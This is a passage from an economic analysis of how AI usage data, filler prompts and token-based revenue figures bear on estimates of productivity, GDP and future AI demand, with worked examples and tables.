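Anthropic based its first estimate on 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude read each one and estimated how long a professional would have needed for the task without AI, and how long the user took with it. It estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut this by about 80%.

Anthropic then matched the conversations to a government list of the tasks in each occupation. It weighted each task by its share of working time and by the occupation's share of all US wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample. It estimated that current models could raise labour productivity by 1.8% a year for ten years, and TFP by about 1.1% a year. Over the decade, this TFP gain is about 16 times Acemoglu's estimate.

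The calculation assumes that everyone who does these tasks will use AI for them within ten years. It also leaves out any time people spend checking or correcting the answer after the conversation. Anthropic presents the result as an illustration of what current use implies, not a forecast, and notes that better models could make the effect larger.

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with one million conversations and one million requests that businesses and developers had sent directly to its models. It also made two corrections:

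| Increase in labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year | Claude conversations | Direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for tasks where Claude fails | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Also allowing for bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A bottleneck is an essential task that AI does not speed up. A teacher may plan lessons faster with AI but still spends the same hours in the classroom. The last row assumes that workers can only partly make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones. If they could switch easily, the original 1.8 points would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6.

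Filler could affect this kind of estimate by making a rare task count, since a task is included only if it appears in at least 200 of the million conversations. Repeating a prompt does not increase a task's weight, which depends on wages and working time. Anthropic chose the cut-off of 200 because it reproduced the earlier result. With a cut-off of 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. The choice of cut-off therefore matters far more than any plausible amount of filler, especially since the conversations came from Anthropic's free and individual plans, where employers' quotas probably have little influence.

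Claude's time estimates may also be too generous. Its average estimated saving of 80% would mean that a task takes a fifth of the time. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 26% of US adults who use AI at work said that a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with its help. Among Anthropic's own staff, 59% said the same, so the company's experience is a poor guide to other workplaces.

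Another problem with chat logs, according to Bick and colleagues, is that classifiers tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. An estimate that then spreads the gain across all those occupations will include gains for people who do not use AI.

Anthropic has since published a tool that lets people try out their own assumptions, including how fast AI is adopted. According to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), its scenarios range from a gentle boost in growth to soaring GDP with nearly 14% of workers losing their jobs to AI.

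### When the count of users is wrong

Suppose 30% of workers use AI for real work and each becomes 10% more productive, so the economy gains 3%. Another 10% of workers send only filler prompts and gain nothing, but they still count as users, which raises measured adoption to 40%.

If 40% of a company's employees count as AI users, but a quarter of those are false users, and real users gain 10% in productivity, a researcher who compares counted users with everyone else will find a difference of 7.5%. Multiplying 7.5% by 40% gives the correct company-wide gain of 3%, because the false users make the group larger and its average gain smaller, and the two errors cancel out. If the researcher instead multiplies 40% by the 10% gain from a trial with no false users, the estimate is 4%, which is a third too high.

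Hidden use causes the opposite problem. Suppose AI raises a user's output by 10%, and 40% of workers use it but only 30% are counted as users. The hidden users are among the 70% recorded as non-users, and raise that group's average output by about 1.4%. Comparing the two groups therefore shows a gain of about 8.6%, and multiplying that by 30% gives 2.6%, while the true figure is 4%. The estimate leaves out the hidden users' gains and, because those gains raise the comparison group's output, understates the gains of the counted users. Using the 10% gain from a trial instead gives 3%, which is still too low but closer.

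| | False users only | Hidden users only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who truly use AI | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Workers who count as users | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| True gain for the economy | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Estimate from comparing the two groups | 3% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Estimate using the gain from a trial | 4% | 3% | 4% |

In the last column, 10% of workers are false users and 10% are hidden users. These cancel out, so the adoption rate is correct, but the comparison still misses more than 40% of the gain. In all three cases, the comparison's error equals the average gain among people counted as non-users. A researcher choosing between the methods should therefore worry about hidden use when comparing groups, and about the accuracy of the total count when using a trial.

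These examples assume that everyone would be equally productive without AI, that each real user gains the same amount, and that the trial reflects ordinary work. The first assumption is the least realistic. If the real users in the first example would have been 5% more productive even without AI, the comparison gives 4.5% instead of 3%. That error is larger than the one from combining a trial with an inflated count.

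The results also change if filler takes up working time. If each false user loses 1% of their output to it, the true gain falls from 3% to 2.9%. The comparison still gives the correct figure, because the loss shows up in the counted group, while the trial-based estimate stays at 4%. But the comparison is wrong if the loss falls on other people. Suppose false users' own output is unchanged, but the 60% who don't count as users each lose 0.5% of their output dealing with pointless AI-generated documents. The true gain is then 2.7%, but the comparison gives 3.2%, because the non-users' lower output widens the gap between the two groups, and the whole gap is counted as a benefit of using AI.

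Errors in national figures are probably much smaller than in these examples. If 5% of workers had a quota like the earlier one, the adoption rate would be about one point too high. If 40% of workers were counted as users, a trial-based estimate would then be 2–3% too high, so a true gain of 3.9% would appear as 4%. Hidden use probably matters more, because the Census Bureau's main question misses some firms whose workers use AI.

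Confusing the share of workers who use AI with the share of work hours in which they use it greatly inflates productivity estimates. According to the FRED Blog, 39.2% of workers had used AI in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, but it was used in only 6.3% of work hours. The time savings workers reported imply that they were about 34% more productive in those hours. Multiplying 34% by the share of workers instead of the share of hours would give a gain of 13%, about six times the gain implied by the reported savings.

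### What wasted tokens do to GDP

GDP is the value of the final goods and services a country produces. When a firm buys tokens for everyday work, national accountants treat them as an intermediate input, like electricity, and subtract their cost from the value of what the firm produces. Wasted tokens therefore don't raise GDP by themselves.

Suppose a tax adviser sells $1 million of advice to households and buys $50,000 of tokens from a US supplier, including $20,000 for filler. Ignoring other purchases, the supplier adds $50,000 to GDP and the adviser adds $950,000. Without the filler, the supplier would add $30,000 and the adviser $970,000. The total is $1 million in both cases, so the filler only moves $20,000 of income from the adviser to the supplier.

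The result depends on who buys the tokens and why. The table shows the effect of $100 of waste if nothing else changes and the supplier uses no imported inputs.

| Buyer and purpose | Effect on US GDP |
|---|---|
| US firm, for everyday work, from a US supplier | None |
| US firm, as part of the cost of software it builds for itself | Up to +$100 |
| US government agency | +$100 |
| Foreign firm, from a US supplier | +$100, as an export |
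| US firm, from a foreign supplier | −$100, as an import |

In-house software is the exception that matters most for tokenmaxxing. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, counts software that a firm builds for its own long-term use as investment. This software isn't sold and has no market price, so the bureau values it at what it cost to produce. If that cost includes tokens an engineer spent on pointless prototypes, the waste can appear in GDP as investment. Most government services also have no price and pose a similar problem, but the usual measure of US labour productivity covers only businesses outside farming, so waste by government agencies does not affect it.

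The sums are small compared with the economy. Meta's token use in the spring of 2026 would have cost about $11 billion a year at list prices. Even if all those tokens had been wasted and counted as software investment, they would have added less than 0.04% to a GDP of roughly $30 trillion.

Data centres have a larger effect on GDP. They count as investment when companies build them, regardless of what customers later do with the tokens. Construction work and US-made equipment raise GDP directly, but imported chips do not, because they are counted as investment and then subtracted as imports. A building boom can therefore raise GDP before AI has made anyone more productive, and would do so even if part of the demand was filler.

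Official figures on what firms spend on AI are only beginning to appear. Goldschlag writes that the Census Bureau planned to ask about AI expenses in the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, but by mid-2026 it had published data only for 2023.

### What executives and productivity data show

About nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity so far. If AI had already made most firms much more productive, their executives should have noticed. According to Goldschlag, only 39–42% expected no effect over the next three years.

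This contradicts workers' reports less than it seems to. A saving of 2.17% of hours is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone. An executive could easily miss a gain of that size or attribute it to a good quarter. But the survey makes a much larger gain unlikely. If nine tenths of the economy had gained nothing, the remaining tenth would have to be 18% more productive to raise the total by 1.8%.

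US labour productivity rose by an average of 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019, and by 2.16% a year from the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to mid-2025. The faster growth added up to about 1.9% over those two and a half years. AI's estimated contribution of 1.3% would account for about two thirds of that, which is possible but hard to establish. Productivity growth varies for many reasons, and relatively few people used AI at work early in the period. Bick and colleagues also found that productivity had accelerated more in industries whose workers reported larger time savings, but they caution that this correlation does not show that AI caused the acceleration.

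Data from 2026 remain inconclusive. Fortune (2026) reported a Kansas City Fed analysis that found the recent improvement in productivity was "not yet broad-based", with a small set of industries accounting for most of it. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* put the probability that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth at 25% in the first quarter of 2026. That estimate concerns lasting growth from any cause, so it does not rule out a one-off gain of 1% or 2% from AI.

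### Why large savings are hard to find in the data

Gaming of usage metrics explains little of the gap between the time savings workers report and the productivity gains in national data. False users add very little to the reported savings, and the people who report saving hours a week are mostly real users. If their estimates are wrong, they more likely misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Gaming could explain much more of the gap inside a company that estimates savings by multiplying logged prompts by an assumed number of minutes saved.

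Workers may also save time without producing more. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found that AI reduced working time by 3.8%. The time workers saved was almost uncorrelated with changes in their output, because they took most of the saved time as leisure at work. An employee who finishes early but stays at their desk still records eight hours, so measured productivity does not rise even though the employee is better off.

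Most of the Danish AI users in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey said they spent the saved time on other tasks, so Danish and Korean workplaces may differ. The Korean result is still a reason to distrust any estimate that counts every saved hour as output. If half the saved time became leisure, the 1.8% gain in labour productivity would fall to 0.9%.

Delay is another plausible explanation. Fortune reports that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms, and that computers did not show up in productivity data until the late 1990s. Goldschlag cites a study of US manufacturers by McElheran and colleagues (2025), which found that AI lowered productivity at first and improved performance later. This supports the idea of a J-curve, although factories that adopted earlier kinds of AI may be a poor guide to offices using chatbots. Executives' expectations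 also fit this explanation, but people who have paid for a technology often expect it to pay off soon.

Some real gains may be missing from the statistics. Suppose a lawyer who bills by the hour drafts a contract in two hours instead of four, so the client pays half as much for the same contract. If statisticians do not record the lower price, the lawyer's output appears to have halved along with the hours, and measured productivity does not change. Better writing or fewer mistakes can also go unmeasured. This problem existed long before AI, however, so it explains the gap only if AI has made it worse.

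Finally, the true effect may have been small so far. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% over ten years is 0.07 points a year, too little to detect in national data. His inputs now look too low, since workers already report savings on more of their work than he expected AI to affect, and the tools have improved greatly. But a gain of around 1% by mid-2026 would be consistent with nearly all the evidence. In that case, workers would have overestimated their savings or taken part of them as leisure, most executives would have noticed nothing, and the rise in national productivity would have been too small to distinguish from normal variation.

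Better data could help separate these explanations. Goldschlag recommends linking firms' answers about AI use to records of their employees. If the Census Bureau also linked the answers to sales and asked whether firms set usage targets, researchers could compare firms over several years. If delay is the main explanation, productivity should rise first at firms that adopted AI early. If filler is an important one, firms with targets should report more AI use than similar firms without them, but no more output per hour.

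## Forecasts of AI demand built on token sales

Filler has little effect on estimates of national productivity, but it can raise AI companies' sales because customers pay the same for a wasted token as for a useful one. Investors and analysts use those sales to forecast how many chips and data centres the world will need. After companies began to control their AI costs in the summer of 2026, business spending on tokens almost stopped growing but did not collapse. Falling prices could explain most of the slowdown, and nobody knows how much of the earlier demand was filler.

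### From a filler prompt to an order for chips

Suppose employees competing on a leaderboard waste $1 million of Anthropic's tokens in four weeks. Their employer pays the bill, and Anthropic records $1 million of revenue. Anthropic also reports a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), the company multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. The contest therefore adds $13 million to the run rate, even if the employer closes the leaderboard the next day.

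A higher run rate can support a higher valuation. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion for its November stock market listing, about 18.5 times its October run rate of $81 billion. If investors had applied that multiple to every dollar of run rate, the contest would have added $240 million to Anthropic's value. But investors also consider costs and competition, and Anthropic warned them in its filing that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

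AI companies order computing capacity because they expect sales to keep growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. About half of that cost falls after 2030, but an employer can stop paying within a month for AI use that only inflates its adoption metrics.

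Share prices of AI suppliers respond to the same sales figures. On 4 December, Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Nvidia's chief executive had testified at a Senate hearing the day before, which is another possible cause of its fall.

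### Forecasts that start from tokens

In May 2026, Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* predicted that the world would use 120 quadrillion tokens a month by 2030, 24 times as many as in 2026. The bank's analysts simulated agents doing jobs such as booking travel and answering customers' calls, and counted the tokens used. They also forecast that 12% of knowledge workers would use agents by 2030.

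The forecast of 120 quadrillion tokens a month comes mainly from assumed future tasks, so filler in today's total would not change it much. Filler would, however, lower the starting point for useful consumption. A 24-fold rise implies about 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026. If a fifth of those were filler, useful consumption would have to grow 30-fold to reach the forecast.

In June, Goldman said that the large cloud companies might invest about $1.1 trillion in 2027, compared with Wall Street's estimate of $920 billion, the Chinese news service Cailian Press reported. It linked the two forecasts because more tokens require more chips, data centres and power.

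Other forecasters start from current consumption, so filler is more likely to distort their forecasts. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenomics Model*, a product for investors, mainly tracks token consumption but also forecasts hardware demand. The investment newsletter I/O Fund treats token volume as proof of demand. It reports that Dell raised its 2028 forecast to 57 quadrillion tokens, and argues that this is far too low because the world already uses about 135 quadrillion a year. However, Dell may be counting different tokens.

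Forecasts of token use differ by more than filler could plausibly explain. *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (Amir, 2026) reports a forecast of 317 billion tokens a second by 2030, up from 5 billion now. That is about 820 quadrillion a month, nearly seven times Goldman's figure. Even if half of all current tokens were filler, removing them would only halve a forecast.

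### Real revenue that may not last

According to Digital Today, CNBC reported in April that token consumption might greatly overstate demand for AI because employees were trying to raise their counts. This is a good reason to doubt token counts as a measure of usefulness, but the revenue is still real, since the vendor has supplied the computing and been paid for it. However, the customer may not buy the same amount again, which is a problem for forecasters.

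Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst as saying that investors must believe Anthropic can turn "today's surging consumption into durable recognized revenue". Useful consumption might disappear as well as filler, since a company may need millions of tokens to rewrite an old program and none once it has finished. Filler can also last for years if the employer keeps its quota.

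Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings wrote a report recommending that companies use AI with more discipline. "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI," he told the Associated Press in July. O'Brien writes that tokenmaxxing boosted revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI, but does not say by how much.

Spending could not have kept growing as fast as it did in the spring, even if every token had been useful. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told O'Brien that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. Wang gave the example of a company paying $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month. If that bill doubled every two months for a year, it would reach $256 million a month. A slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the earlier use was worthless.

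### Spending after companies began to control costs

Spending growth fell sharply after July in both Ramp's payment data and figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models.

| Period in 2026 | Data | Change in tokens used | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Ramp | Not given | +42% |
| August | OpenRouter | +47% | +7% |
| August and September together | Ramp | Not given | +1.5% |
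| October | Ramp | Faster growth than spending | +1.65% |
| Four weeks to about 1 December | OpenRouter | +39% | About zero |

The July, September and December figures come from Sina Finance's *Token支出增速出现停滞高盛警示AI投资逻辑生变* (2026) ("Token spending growth stalls"). OpenRouter's August figures come from Zhao's *每百万Token跌破1美元* ("Below $1 per million tokens"). The October figures, which cover all AI spending, come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

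OpenRouter's customers used many more tokens and paid less for each, about 27% less in August and about 28% less in the later period. If companies had only removed filler, token use would have fallen and the price per token would have stayed the same. Zhao cites a price index that fell from about $2.05 per million tokens in May to $0.97 at the end of August. The index can fall because vendors cut prices or because customers move to cheaper models.

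Cost control probably caused some of that fall in price. Wang said that many people used one of Anthropic's more expensive models for everything, including emails, and that companies were looking for tools to send easy requests to cheaper models. A company that does this can cut its bill without employees sending fewer prompts. Vendors were also competing on price, and Chinese companies were offering open models at a fraction of the cost of the leading American ones.

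Rising token volume does not prove that filler has disappeared, either. Real use may have grown enough to offset a cut in filler, or employees may be sending more filler because it costs less. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, told O'Brien that cheap Chinese models might prolong tokenmaxxing a little, although he thought the industry was turning against it.

If token spending at the companies in Ramp's data had grown by 10% a month, the rate that a Goldman executive cited as normal before a later slowdown, it would have risen 21% in two months. It rose only 1.5%, which left it 16% below that level. By this rough estimate, cuts in filler could have caused the whole shortfall if prices had not changed, but prices fell so much that the true effect of the cuts was probably far smaller.

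*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share of weekly business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Agents running constantly would use about 14% of their weekly tokens on Sunday. Fewer employees may be leaving agents running over the weekend to raise their counts, but the share would also fall if ordinary weekday use grew faster than weekend use. The finding also weakens forecasts that assume agents already do much of their work without people starting it.

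Demand is also spreading to work that has little to do with usage targets. Customer support accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian suggests companies are using models to run customer service chatbots. Engineering still accounted for 72%, but its spending was below its summer peak even though usage had risen.

When tokens get cheaper, usage can grow so much that total spending rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says Anthropic can earn more despite lower prices if usage grows fast enough. After a 28% price cut, customers have to use 39% more tokens for revenue to stay the same. OpenRouter's customers increased their usage by almost exactly that much in the autumn, so vendors served more tokens without earning more.

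This weakens one argument in Goldman's May forecast, that cloud companies' margins would improve because the cost of producing tokens was falling faster than their price. The bank estimated that this cost was falling by 60–70% a year. The price index fell by more than half in about three months, though part of that fall came from cheaper models, which also cost less to run. According to Sina Finance, Goldman later disclosed that analysts had cut their forecasts of AI investment by about 10% for 2027 and by 30–40% for later years.

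### What happened to the vendors

In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that companies cutting their AI spending could weaken Anthropic's revenue as it prepared to go public. Revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but quarterly revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

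Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by roughly $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. The company said that discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million, which would explain around two fifths of the slowdown. Customers switching to cheaper models, competition and less filler usage could all have contributed to the rest.

Anthropic's run rate then rose by about 14% in October, although its token sales to Ramp's customers grew by only 0.5%. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and Anthropic also sells subscriptions, so a slowdown in Ramp's data does not establish that the whole market has slowed. Over the year to September, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. Most of these companies were probably not buying mainly filler.

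OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, while companies were introducing caps. At the end of November, its run rate was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) ("OpenAI is trapped in growth") says OpenAI had expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

News reports blame the revenue plateau on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI did not release that model until 17 November. If the plateau began in October, the model can't explain its start. Competition from Anthropic and Google more plausibly explains the earlier weakness. Individual users also spent less than OpenAI had expected, which employers' cuts to filler usage can't explain.

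Ehsan reports that Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% in the third quarter and Google's by 103%. Use of Microsoft's Copilot also grew quickly, but many of its customers pay by the seat, so filler has less effect on Copilot revenue. These results are evidence against a collapse in demand, but they do not show how much of the token use was filler. Some of the cloud revenue also came from AI companies in which Amazon and Google had invested.

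### Circular investment and Luria's two views

Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst who criticised Amazon's rankings, also worried about what he called "circular activity", in which large technology companies invest in their own suppliers and customers. For example, if a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud, the cloud company reports $8 billion of revenue although no outside customer has yet paid for AI.

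Some companies that encouraged heavy token use also owned shares in the developers selling the tokens. Ehsan reports that Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Such a company can benefit when AI sales look strong, even if some of its own token use is wasted. This conflict of interest does not show that Amazon encouraged padding to raise Anthropic's value.

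Luria did not think AI demand was mostly an illusion. In May, he told Roytburg that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown from roughly zero to more than $70 billion in two years and represented "real economic activity". He thought the large technology companies accounted for a disproportionate share of demand only to the extent that they employed many programmers.

Meta's token use shows how uncertain that share is. Orosz gave two estimates of Meta's monthly bill, $100 million and $900 million. If Meta had bought every token from OpenAI or Anthropic, these would equal about 2% and 15% of that combined revenue. The lower figure fits Luria's view, while the higher one would make Meta a very important customer on its own.

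Ramp's data show heavy concentration among other buyers. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest users peaked in July. In October it rose again, to a median of $10,200 per employee per month. If a fifth of the spending by the 1% that provide most of the revenue were filler, and other companies had none, filler would be 16% of the two vendors' revenue. A change in policy at relatively few companies could therefore affect the whole market.

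Moody's is concerned about the cloud companies' debt as well as about demand. According to Zhao, it has warned that heavy investment is reducing their free cash flow (the cash left after investment), and that they must also meet lease commitments, which do not appear as bonds. These companies could have trouble paying for new data centres if prices fell faster than useful demand grew.

### How far demand could fall

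Let s be the share of business tokens that is filler, and c the fraction of that filler that companies cut. If nothing else changes, the cuts cause a one-time drop in demand of s × c. For example, if 30% of tokens are filler and companies cut half of that filler, demand falls by 15%. Growth of 50% a year would make up that loss in 4.8 months.

| Filler share (s) | Fraction cut (c) | Fall in demand | Recovery at 50% growth a year | Recovery at 20% growth a year |
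|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 1.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 4.8 months | 10.7 months |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 15 months | 34 months |

Filler distorts a forecast more if the forecaster mistakes its growth for growth in useful demand than if it only inflates the starting total. Suppose useful demand rises from 100 to 150 in a year while filler rises from zero to 64, taking total demand from 100 to 214. A forecaster who assumes the total will grow at the same rate for two more years will predict about 980. If useful demand keeps growing by 50% a year and all the filler disappears, actual demand will be only about 340, roughly a third of the forecast. Using the correct 50% growth rate but leaving filler in the starting total would give 482, which is 43% too high.

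There is no public industry-wide figure for s, and the 31% from the Chinese medical-device company is a share of queries, not tokens. Big Technology's *The Token Reckoning is Here and It’s Not What You Think* says that only 18% of tokens go towards things that ship, but the other 82% is not all filler, since much useful work with agents never ships.

Meta could estimate its share of filler by reviewing a sample of its agent sessions. To estimate s, researchers would need such reviews at many companies, with and without usage targets, including most of the heaviest spenders. Vendors have the token records but often don't know what happened to the output, so their customers would have to take part. To estimate c, researchers could compare the change in token use at companies that dropped their targets with the change at similar companies that kept them. Counting tokens rather than dollars would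 keep price cuts from looking like cuts in filler.
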